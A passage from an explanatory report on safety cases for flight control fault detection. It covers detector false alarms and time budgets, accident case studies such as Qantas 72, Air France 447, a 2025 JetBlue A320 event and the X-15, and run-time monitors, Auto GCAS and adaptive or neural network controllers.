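A safety case should also explain where a figure like 99% comes from. Engineers usually list the possible faults and work out, by test or analysis, what share the detector would catch. A fault missing from the list does not lower the figure. The air data unit on Qantas 72 met Airbus's specification for undetected failures.

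One common way to reduce false alarms is a persistence check, which makes the detector wait until the signs of a fault have lasted for a set time. This helps because many false alarms come from brief disturbances, such as a gust or electrical noise. If a half-second check removed 95% of the false alarms in the example and the detector still caught the same faults, there would be five false alarms per million hours, and 66% of all alarms would be true.

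The other way is independent confirmation, in which a different method has to agree that there is a fault. Suppose the second method confirms 99% of real faults and only 1% of false alarms. About 9.8 true alarms and one false alarm remain, so 91% are true. But the system now misses 0.2 faults per million hours instead of 0.1, because either method can miss one. Confirmation also helps less if the same gust can disturb both methods.

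### The time budget

Information about a fault also has to arrive while the system can still use it. This gives a budget:

detection delay + decision time + reconfiguration time < time until the aircraft leaves its safe envelope

Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and the system registering it. Decision time is how long the automation or the pilot takes to choose a response. Reconfiguration time is how long the response takes to work, for example while another computer takes over and moves the control surfaces. A safety case should compare the longest plausible total of these three times with the shortest plausible time available before a response would be too late, because averages would hide the flights on which the response came too late.

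The time available to identify a fault depends on the fault and the phase of flight. An aircraft that loses a navigation receiver in cruise may be safe for many minutes, but one whose elevator moves fully down at high speed may have less than a second or two.

Persistence checks use up this time. The following made-up example uses the detector from the previous example. The aircraft leaves its safe envelope two seconds after the fault, and decision and reconfiguration together take 0.8 seconds. For simplicity, the persistence check is the only detection delay, and the detector always catches 99% of faults.

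| Persistence check | False alarms per million hours | Share of alarms that are true | Total response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9% | 0.8 seconds |
| 0.5 seconds | 5 | 66% | 1.3 seconds |
| 1 second | 1 | 91% | 1.8 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.2 | 98% | 2.3 seconds (too late) |

The longest check gives the most trustworthy alarms, but every one of them comes too late to save the aircraft.

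A designer can ease this conflict by having the system do something harmless while it waits. When one of the A330's angle-of-attack readings looked wrong, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. Airbus told the ATSB that this was the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. The persistence check took one second, so the computers could reject a bad source before they needed a new value.

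The waiting time can also vary with the phase of flight. On the A330, the protection that lowers the nose to prevent a stall acts at once when the aircraft is more than 500 feet above the ground. Below that height, it acts only after the angle of attack has stayed too high for two seconds. The delay means a slower response to a real stall near the ground, but it prevents a brief false reading from pushing the nose down.

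A persistence check can also miss intermittent faults, a drawback that is not in the table. If a fault keeps appearing for 0.9 seconds and then vanishing, a one-second check will never register it. A detector could instead count brief disagreements over several minutes, but it would also count harmless disturbances.

### Detecting a change or flying without detection

Under the University of York's outline for adaptive flight control, a system can either detect changes in the aircraft's condition or use a controller that does not need to detect them. Alexander and colleagues focus mainly on the moment when an aircraft passes from normal to abnormal flight, or from abnormal towards unsafe flight. The control system may need to change mode then, and changing at the wrong time can itself be dangerous.

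A developer who chooses explicit detection has to support three subgoals:

- The flight control sensors can detect or infer the edge of the safe region, such as the start of a stall.
- The system enters the right mode soon enough to act before the aircraft becomes unsafe.
- Detection is accurate enough that the system is acceptably unlikely to enter an abnormal mode by mistake.

These subgoals closely match claims 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The word "infer" matters in the first subgoal because sensors generally cannot measure damage directly, and no single sensor can measure where the edge of the safe region lies. Alexander and colleagues expect the timing subgoal to be particularly hard to meet if the controller is still adapting while it responds.

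A developer who omits detection has only one subgoal, which is to give the controller enough capability and authority to keep correcting the aircraft's motion without detecting that anything has changed. If a damaged wing makes the aircraft roll left, the controller applies whatever opposite roll is needed, just as it would for a gust.

This removes the detection delay and the risk of changing mode because of a false alarm. It may also let the aircraft cope with the loss of sensors that only the detector needs. But Alexander and colleagues note that this advantage probably disappears if the controller needs the same sensors to fly. They add that if the system cannot reliably detect when the aircraft crosses between regions, the adaptive rules must have authority throughout the flight envelope. The developer must then show that those rules are safe in ordinary flight as well as after damage.

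This choice also does not remove the need to check the sensors, because a controller can respond to the aircraft's motion only as the sensors measure it. If a sensor falsely indicates that the wing is about to stall, a controller with no fault detection could push the nose down just as firmly as a conventional one. At most, the approach replaces damage detection, so the developer still has to support the part of claim 2 about sensor readings.

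### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. One of its three air data units began to send occasional wildly wrong values, or spikes, for angle of attack and every other measurement. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain flew by hand. About two minutes after the first spikes, the flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

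The ATSB traced the pitch-down to the way the computers filtered angle of attack. The computers normally averaged reading 1, from the left, and reading 2, from the right, and limited how fast the result could change. They did not use the median of all three readings because the two sensors on the right could be wrong together. If reading 1 or 2 strayed too far from that median, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than one second, they also rejected the source of that reading for the rest of the flight.

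At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers needed a fresh value. They took the current average of readings 1 and 2 without comparing it with reading 3 and without limiting the change. In almost every case this was safe, because a brief spike would have ended and the persistence check would have removed a longer fault. But two separate spikes could get through if the second was present at exactly the wrong moment. Airbus reproduced the pitch-down in a simulation with these values:

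| Time after the first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | 50.6° (false) | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Under 1 second, after the spike ended | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds, during another spike | 50.6° (false) | 2.3° | About 26° |

An angle of attack of 26 degrees would have meant the aircraft was in or near a stall. Two protections responded as designed. One moved the elevator by 4 degrees to prevent a stall, and the other added 6 degrees to counter a tendency for the nose to rise at high speed. The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the controls did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it climbed back. Less than three minutes later, a more complicated series of spikes caused a second, milder pitch-down.

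The computers had enough information to reject the spikes, because the other two units worked normally throughout the flight. The voting missed the fault because each spike was too short for the persistence check, and the faulty unit's own tests missed it too. The unit reported a fault in its inertial half, which measures attitude and motion, but continued to label its air data as valid. The computers accepted or rejected the two halves separately. They could have rejected the whole unit because of the inertial fault, but they would then have lost good air data whenever only the inertial half failed.

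The system also registered faults in computers that were working as specified. The command and monitor channels sampled the air data at slightly different times, so a spike made their calculations briefly disagree. After the first pitch-down, the system therefore moved control of the elevators to another computer. But that computer ran the same filter on the same bad data and produced the second pitch-down. Meanwhile, the crew received false stall and overspeed warnings and several fault messages, but no message that the air data were wrong.

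Airbus introduced the gap in the filter while trying to fix a different problem. It had started with the A320's filter, which did not hold old values. After the 1991 test flight in which two wrong sensors outvoted the correct one, Airbus redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second hold. The A320 kept its own filter, and the ATSB concluded that spikes like those on Qantas 72 would not have significantly affected it.

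Airbus tested the new design, and its safety assessment of the flight control system ran to more than 2,000 pages. The assessment listed the outcome that later occurred, a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but identified only one possible cause, which was two air data sources being wrong at once. Airbus had considered spikes from a single source and concluded that the filter could handle them. The air data unit manufacturer's failure analysis did not include repeated, undetected spikes, so it gave Airbus no reason to reconsider.

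A safety case could have made the same mistake. It would have had plenty of evidence for the subclaim that no single air data fault can cause a pitch-down, and the defeater depended on timing that nobody had imagined. Airbus told the ATSB that testing every combination of inputs to such a complex system was not practical. That is true, but engineers could have done a more targeted search by listing every moment when the filter accepted a value with fewer checks than usual and asking what would happen if that value was wrong.

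The aircraft also met its numerical safety target despite the error. This was the only known pitch-down of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and the ATSB classified its effects as hazardous, a category that allows about one event in 10 million hours. The investigators thought a worse outcome very unlikely because the protections could do less near the ground. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. Meeting the target was therefore some evidence that the aircraft was acceptably safe, but not that the system detected every important fault.

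Airbus redesigned the filter after the accident, and the unit's manufacturer agreed to improve its built-in tests. The ATSB found that many of the spikes probably arose when the unit attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, but it could not determine what triggered this. Investigators judged a software bug and electromagnetic interference unlikely and had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip.

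### The A320 computer recall

Particles from space became the main suspected cause of another pitch-down 17 years later. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command in smooth air at 35,000 feet. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries.

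The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes a pitch-down that probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other and lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's service report, which recorded a pitch fault in the second ELAC.

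On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), identified the vulnerable computer as the ELAC B running software version L104. Earlier software versions on the ELAC B were not affected. In the worst case, the elevator could move by itself and overload the aircraft's structure.

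European and US regulators issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to return affected aircraft to the previous software, L103+, before their next flight, except for a flight without passengers to a place where mechanics could do the work. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft might need it, at three hours of work each.

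If Airbus is right, radiation alone cannot explain the event, because the same type of computer was not vulnerable with older software. Something in L104 must have made corrupted data more dangerous or harder to detect. Daniels guesses that the update added a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software did not keep three copies of its critical data, but Airbus has not published enough detail to test this. He also suspects that particles flip bits quite often at cruising altitude and that most aircraft systems are designed well enough to cope.

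The alert lists L104 as supporting Safety Beyond Standard, a programme through which Airbus is bringing newer protections against loss of control to older types of aircraft. An update meant to improve safety can still weaken the system's ability to handle faults. Evidence for claim 2 therefore applies only to a particular version of the software on particular hardware, and the manufacturer has to check it again after each change, even one that seems unrelated to fault detection.

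The event also shows why the time budget should include reconfiguration. If the BEA's preliminary account is correct, the aircraft pitched down while a second computer was taking over, so the response to a fault may have been part of the problem. The published accounts do not give separate times for detection and changeover. In the worst case Airbus describes, the time available could be much shorter than four or five seconds, because a large elevator movement at cruising speed can overload the structure before the aircraft has lost much height.

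The cause is still uncertain. Airbus's alert presents the vulnerability as a finding, but the NTSB record calls the software design only a "possible contributing factor" and describes the investigation as ongoing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency directive in July 2026, still describes Airbus's assessment as preliminary. It keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install other approved versions as well as L103+. Regulators were right to act before they knew the cause, because thousands of aircraft were in service and a structural failure was possible. A safety case for any replacement software would need stronger evidence, including tests in which engineers corrupt data inside the computer and measure how long the system takes to detect the error and recover.

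## What the system does when it finds a fault

When a flight control system detects a fault, it can disconnect and hand control to the pilot, keep working with fewer functions, or switch to healthy equipment and keep all its functions. Each response requires different status information and leaves the pilot with different work.

| Response | Status information it needs | What the pilot has to do |
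|---|---|---|
| Disconnect and hand over | That something is wrong, though not which part | Take over at once, work out what has happened and fly without the lost equipment |
| Continue with reduced functions | Which functions depend on the failed part | Learn which functions and protections have gone, and fly accordingly |
| Reconfigure and continue in full | Which part has failed, and that its replacement is healthy | Little at first, but the aircraft now has fewer spares, which may affect where to land |

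Disconnecting requires the least information, because a computer can switch itself off without identifying which sensor is wrong. The pilot then has to work that out, often from the same conflicting readings, while also flying the aircraft.

Reconfiguring may require no action from the pilot, but the system has to identify the failed part correctly. If it gets the diagnosis wrong, it switches off healthy equipment and leaves the faulty part in use. The replacement must also be free of the same fault. On Qantas flight 72, a second computer took over the elevators and then pitched the nose down again, because it ran the same filter on the same bad data.

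A system can continue with reduced functions without replacing the failed part, but it needs a correct list of everything that depends on that part. If the list leaves something out, a protection may act on false data, and if it includes too much, the aircraft loses protections that would still have worked.

One failure can produce several responses. When Air France flight 447 lost its airspeed data, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers kept working with fewer protections.

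### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, the A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes earlier, and two copilots were at the controls. The BEA's final report reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autothrottle disconnects too. The left airspeed display drops from about 275 knots to 60. The aircraft starts to roll right, and the stall warning sounds briefly twice. | The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up. |
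| 11 seconds | The flight controls have changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections. | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law. The pilot flying raises the nose to as much as 11 degrees. |
| 31 seconds | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing. | The other pilot has asked several times for a descent, and the pilot flying has lowered the nose a little. |
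| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. | The pilot flying selects takeoff thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
| About 1 minute | All three airspeed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. | The pilot flying keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The aircraft is falling through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet per minute. The airspeed readings become invalid, and the stall warning stops. | The captain returns. |
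| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends. | |

The left airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the crew had kept the pitch and thrust roughly as they were, they would soon have had usable readings again. They could not have known this at the time, but an automatic system that held the aircraft steady for even a minute might have helped a great deal.

Within about 11 seconds, one of the crew had named both the loss of airspeed and the change of mode. But according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, a summary of the BEA's findings, neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The BEA's training records show that both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous year or so. A record of such an exercise is therefore weak evidence that pilots can take over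 from the automation in cruise.

Later in the fall, the stall warning stopped when the airspeed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was deeply stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot flying eventually pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. In effect, the design treated a lack of valid data as the absence of a stall. A system that keeps running with reduced functions needs a safe rule for every input it might lose.

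AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's account of the causes, which includes the inconsistent airspeeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". A hazard analysis that ends when the autopilot disconnects covers only the airspeeds.

### Automation that never gives up

The only pilot in a reduced-crew operation may be unable to take over, so Alves and colleagues propose a "never give up" capability that would keep the automation flying even outside the conditions it was certified for. They also warn that handovers may become harder as automation improves, because pilots who have left more of the thinking to the system will be less aware of the situation when they have to take over.

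Alves and colleagues give two examples. Air France 447 had working controls but no reliable airspeed readings. United Airlines flight 232 lost all its hydraulic systems in 1989, and the pilots steered by running the engines at different thrusts. Alves and colleagues suggest that an adaptive controller could steer the same way. It would need status information showing that the control surfaces no longer responded and how much thrust each engine could still produce.

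Nobody could certify either kind of flight as safe. A manufacturer would have to claim something more modest, such as that the automation gives the people on board a better chance than disconnecting would. Simulations could support this claim by comparing the two responses from the same starting point. They could not show that the chance was good, and for some failures it would not be.

The other difficulty is preventing the automation from entering an emergency mode by mistake. The harm from such a mistake would depend on what the mode does. Holding pitch and thrust constant for a minute might do little damage to a healthy aircraft in smooth cruise, but switching a healthy aircraft to steering by engine thrust would give up working controls. Each emergency mode therefore needs its own limit on false alarms.

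Alves and colleagues suggest preventing wrong entry with an independent monitor that compares the whole flight with a model of "safe flight". The model can be much simpler than the automation. For example, the automation may need complicated logic to choose when to raise the landing gear, but the monitor might only check that the gear is up above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in an emergency. A human pilot could override the monitor's alarms and record the disagreement for engineers to study later.

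Alves and colleagues think this monitoring could provide the necessary assurance, but they offer no trial results. The monitor would also need its own data sources, or the same iced-up probes could give false readings to both it and the automation.

### Run-time monitors and the simplex arrangement

A run-time monitor is a simple, separate function that checks the system in flight and triggers a response when the aircraft is about to break a safety rule. In the "simplex" arrangement, the response is to change controllers. The arrangement has three parts:

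- a main controller that performs well but is too complicated for anyone to prove safe
- a backup controller that is cruder but that engineers can prove safe within certain limits
- a switching rule, which the monitor applies, for moving from the main controller to the backup

The "trusted backup" design that Hauge and Stølen discuss is an arrangement of this kind.

The switching rule has to act before the aircraft is in trouble. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A state is safe only if the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

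For an aircraft that must stay above a minimum height, a simplified rule would be:

switching height = minimum height + (descent rate × delay) + descent rate² ÷ (2 × pull-up acceleration)

Suppose the minimum is 1,000 feet and the aircraft is descending at 200 feet per second. The backup takes half a second to respond, then slows the descent by 40 feet per second each second. The aircraft falls 100 feet during the delay and 500 feet during the pull-up, so the monitor must switch to the backup at 1,600 feet or higher.

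The altitude at which the monitor must switch to the backup depends on the condition of the aircraft. If a failed actuator halves the pull-up acceleration, the pull-up takes 1,000 feet, and the monitor must switch at 2,100 feet. Without information about the failure, the monitor would still switch at 1,600 feet, and the aircraft would sink to 500 feet. The proof that the backup is safe therefore depends on claim 2 of the overall argument.

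The arrangement's main advantage is that engineers can prove the monitor and backup safe without analysing the main controller in the same depth. They also don't have to repeat the proof each time they change the main controller. Another version leaves the main controller in charge and alters its commands only as much as safety requires, which avoids an abrupt switch.

Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, even when a monitor is present. They also warn that a proof based on a mathematical model no longer holds if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. An airliner's safe limits change with its weight, ice on the wings and damage, so the model has to allow for all three.

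NASA and the FAA jointly funded a study of the approach, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020). The study applied it to automatic landing on a hypothetical electric aircraft that takes off vertically.

### How much a monitor can reduce the risk

Engineers usually cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two complicated channels, because some situations are difficult for both. If one channel fails, the situation is more likely to be a difficult one, so the other channel is also more likely to fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that multiplication is possible if one channel is simple enough that it may contain no relevant faults.

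They started with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two channels could shut down the reactor. The same reasoning applies to a main controller and a monitor. Let pA be the probability that the main controller fails when a situation tests it, and pB the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could make it miss such a failure.

1. An undetected failure requires the main controller to fail and the monitor to miss it.
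2. A faultless monitor never misses a failure, so the monitor must contain a fault.
3. Assume the worst, which is that a faulty monitor misses every failure. The probability of an undetected failure is then at most the probability that the main controller fails and the monitor is faulty.
4. The monitor either contains a fault or does not, whatever situation arises. If pA and pB are already known, a failure of the main controller in one situation gives no further information about the monitor. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

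The result is:

probability of an undetected failure ≤ pA × pB

If the main controller fails in one situation in 10,000 and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the bound is the product, one in 10 million. Alves and colleagues cite this result but misprint it as the monitor's probability multiplied by itself, which would give one in a million here.

The bound holds only under certain conditions:

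- **The monitor must be simple enough to prove.** Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, given strong evidence such as formal proof. If testing reveals even one fault, the claim collapses and engineers have to replace the monitor.
- **The monitor must check the right thing.** "Faultless" means that it catches every breach of the actual safety requirement. A monitor that correctly follows a mistaken specification does not qualify.
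- **The two must not share a cause of failure.** A shared sensor or a shared misunderstanding of the requirements adds its own probability to the total. If that probability is one in 100,000, the total is also about one in 100,000, which is 100 times worse than the bound alone.
- **Doubts about one must not be doubts about the other.** In practice, assessors can only estimate pA and pB. If the main controller fails in testing, they may wonder whether its developers understood the requirements, and this could lower their confidence in the monitor too.
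- **There must be a safe response.** Operators can shut down a reactor, but an aircraft has to keep flying. The bound covers only failures that the monitor misses, so the safety case also has to include failures of the backup.

For a controller that works continuously, the same reasoning applies to a failure rate. If the main controller breaks a safety rule once in 10,000 flight hours, a monitor with a one in 1,000 chance of being faulty reduces undetected failures to at most one in 10 million hours, not counting failures from causes the two share. This rate is low enough for a hazardous failure but not for a catastrophic one.

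The monitor can also trigger a response when nothing is wrong. If the response is only a warning that pilots can check, this may not matter much. If the response could be dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise them.

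Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents in which the choice of what to monitor mattered more than the reliability of the monitor. In one of them, in February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system put the one it rated healthier in charge. That computer had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer discarded that unit's signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms, and they suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning.

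In May 1997, American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled and began rolling rapidly. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft was rolling faster than that, so the monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover. The monitor had followed its specification exactly, but its designers had assumed normal flight, which is risky for equipment that matters most in abnormal flight.

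### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters already use a run-time monitor that can take control from the pilot, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It tracks the aircraft's path relative to the ground and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). In simplex terms, the pilot has the role of the main controller, which nobody can prove safe.

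In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 dove from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. The student's instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. According to Hobbs and colleagues, Auto GCAS took over during the instructor's third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

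Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last, although it is the purpose of the system. To avoid interfering, Auto GCAS waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up. This leaves less room for a late or weak response, but it greatly reduces unwanted manoeuvres. Pilots care about such manoeuvres, and in one study a pilot thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

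The order of priorities also affects how the system should respond when a subsystem fails. Auto GCAS uses hardware and software checks to make sure its manoeuvre requests are safe. If these checks cast doubt on the system's data or on the flight controls, "do no harm" favours leaving the pilot in control, because a sudden 5 g pull-up based on a false position could cause an accident.

After a fault, the system leaves the controls alone, which is reasonable because a pilot is normally already flying. The same approach would not suit an autopilot that is flying while the only pilot deals with a fire, because leaving the controls alone could then do more harm than an imperfect attempt to fly.

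Auto GCAS entered service on F-16s with digital flight control computers in late 2014. By 2023, Hobbs and Li credited it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. These rescues are strong evidence that a simple monitor and a fixed manoeuvre can work in real emergencies. But a count of rescues leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and manoeuvres it made unnecessarily, so it cannot be used to calculate the rate of either error. The manoeuvre would not transfer directly to airliners, since their structures normally have to withstand only about 2.5 g.

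### The European study of automated failure management

The European research project ASCOS tried out safety arguments on two hypothetical systems that would take over more of the pilot's role. *WP4 Final Report* (Roelen, van der Geest and colleagues, 2015) describes both systems.

One project designed a recovery system for airliners that would return the aircraft to stable flight when the pilot pressed a button. A pilot trigger makes false activation less likely than with Auto GCAS, but it works only if the pilot recognizes the danger. The project gave failure to recognize the danger a severity rating of "hazardous". The crew of Air France 447 would probably not have pressed such a button, because they did not recognize the stall. The design also assumed working actuators and undamaged control surfaces, so it could not have helped United 232.

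The other was a failure management system for a remotely piloted cargo aircraft about the size of an Airbus A320. It had two layers. Software inside each aircraft system would handle failures that affected only that system, such as a faulty altitude sensor when its spares still worked. Above it, a central function would monitor the whole aircraft, set priorities when several things went wrong and authorize reconfigurations. The aim was to stay on the planned route if possible. Extra sensors for fire, smoke, vibration and pressure would detect some of what a pilot on board can see, hear or feel.

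*ASCOS certification case study* (Delaigue, Heckmann and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system would share decisions with the remote pilot in its most automated mode.

| Kind of failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Engine fire | The system acts immediately, with the remote pilot as backup |
| Caution that requires action | Loss of some flight control functions | The system normally acts after the remote pilot confirms |
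| Caution for awareness only | Loss of a spare | The system isolates the failed part, switches to another and informs the remote pilot |

The remote pilot could take back control at any time. But the system would ask for confirmation only for some moderate failures. It would act on the most urgent ones without asking, because there may be no time. False alarms about urgent failures would therefore be the most dangerous. A false fire warning, for example, could lead the system to shut down a healthy engine before anyone had checked the warning.

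The project rates loss of the failure management system as a major failure if the remote pilot can take over. It also rates loss of the control link to the pilot as major, because the system can continue the flight, but rates loss of both as catastrophic because neither the pilot nor the system can then back up the other.

Suppose the link and the failure management system each fail once in 100,000 hours, the most that the FAA allows for a major failure. If the failures are independent and the crew learns of each one immediately, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit for a catastrophic failure. But if the failure management system can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, there is on average a one in 200 chance that it has already failed when the link goes down. The combined rate is then one in 20 million hours,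 50 times the limit. If an electrical fault could disable both, the rate would be higher still.

The safety argument started from the claim that the system contributes to acceptably safe operation, which the project defined as at least as safe as equivalent flights with pilots on board. Subclaims covered the system's specification, design, construction, entry into service and continued safety. The team developed only the specification and design claims in detail. Nobody built the system, so the study tested the form of the argument and produced no evidence about how well automated failure management would work.

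Even on paper, Delaigue and colleagues had to adapt their claims to fit existing certification standards. They also concluded that the industry needs a human equivalent of development assurance to cover the tasks they assigned to the remote pilot in their argument.

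## Controllers that adapt or are trained on data

Engineers write the control rules for a conventional autopilot. A computer can instead find the rules, either by training a neural network on data before flight or by adjusting the controller in flight. Both methods make the same part of the safety argument harder to support. Verifying the program that runs a network does not show what the network has learned, because its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Alexander and colleagues suggest defining adaptive systems as those for which a conventional safety argument could be misleading.

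Two standard software checks lose most of their value when a controller is a trained neural network. The first is traceability, which links every piece of code to a requirement. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, training breaks this link because the lowest-level requirements are the trained network itself. The second is structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Full coverage of a network therefore shows almost nothing, whereas in ordinary software it at least shows that the tests tried every branch of the code.

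### Learning before flight and during flight

A network that finishes learning before flight, which the FAA calls "learned" AI, is a fixed program, so engineers can test the exact version that will fly. A controller that keeps learning in flight, which the FAA calls "learning" AI, may behave in ways that no test has covered. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 study for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues point out that such a controller breaks the assumption that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation.

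A controller that learns in flight might save an aircraft after damage nobody foresaw. A network trained beforehand can handle the failures its developers imagined and cases that fall between them. Alexander and colleagues expect learning in flight to work better on real damage, but they call this a hypothesis. Their outline sets different goals for the two kinds of controller.

| When learning happens | What the developer has to show |
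|---|---|
| Before flight | The controller's behaviour is right for the aircraft |
| | The software implements that behaviour as specified |
| During flight | The controller's behaviour is right for the aircraft |
| | Adapting does not make the aircraft less safe where it was already safe |
| | Adapting copes with as much damage and as many failures as possible |
| | The software matches its specification, and later changes cannot corrupt the normal control functions |

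The last goal is easier to support if the developer keeps the learning part separate from a conventional controller. For the goal about damage, Alexander and colleagues think the best available evidence is probably simulation, with an argument that the simulated damage is credible and challenging. They suggest scoring a controller by how far it gets between the point where conventional control fails and the point where no controller could succeed, but doubt there is a simple way to measure this.

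Both kinds of controller must meet the goal about correct behaviour, and a developer can show this in two ways. The first is to run the new controller and a conventional one on the same inputs and compare them. This works only in conditions where the conventional controller is safe, so the developer needs simulated damage to cover the rest. The second is to show that the aircraft handles acceptably, without reference to an older system. Ideally, the evidence would come from the training itself. One of the York researchers had seen a proposal for a neural-network fuel gauge in which statistical control of the training put an upper limit on the gauge's error. Such a limit would be harder to set for a flight controller, because each error changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the controller's next input.

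A developer can also prove limits on what the learned behaviour can do, without predicting the behaviour itself. The limits can be built into the controller or enforced by a separate monitor, as in the simplex arrangement. Alexander and colleagues warn against simply limiting each actuator, because a damaged aircraft may need unusual control movements to stay in the air. They would rather limit the motion of the whole aircraft, but they did not know whether a system could predict the aircraft's path well enough.

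### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller contributed to a fatal X-15 accident in 1967. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from thick air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no effect. To handle this range, the third airframe had an adaptive control system, the Honeywell MH-96, which adjusted its own gain, or how strongly it responded to an error. The system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then reduced it a little. This let it stay close to the highest safe gain without measuring air density.

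On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls as Michael Adams climbed towards 266,000 feet. The aircraft drifted off its heading, and Adams, apparently misreading a display, turned it further away. It entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at roughly 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. The control system then began to oscillate in pitch, which kept it from reducing the gain as the air thickened. The loads passed 15 g, and the aircraft broke up more than 60,000 feet above the ground, killing Adams.

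The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, the misread display and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to the pilot's workload. The adaptive system did not cause the spin, but it probably removed the chance of recovering from the dive that followed. It had worked on 64 earlier flights of the same aircraft, which was good evidence that it would work on planned flights but very weak evidence that it would work in a dive after a spin, when the pilot most needed it to adapt.

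### NASA's F-15 tests

In the mid-2000s, NASA used a modified F-15 fighter to test a neural network that learned in flight. A reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick inputs. A conventional controller was designed to produce that response, and the network added corrections based on the remaining error. For example, if the aircraft pitched too slowly, the network learned to command more movement.

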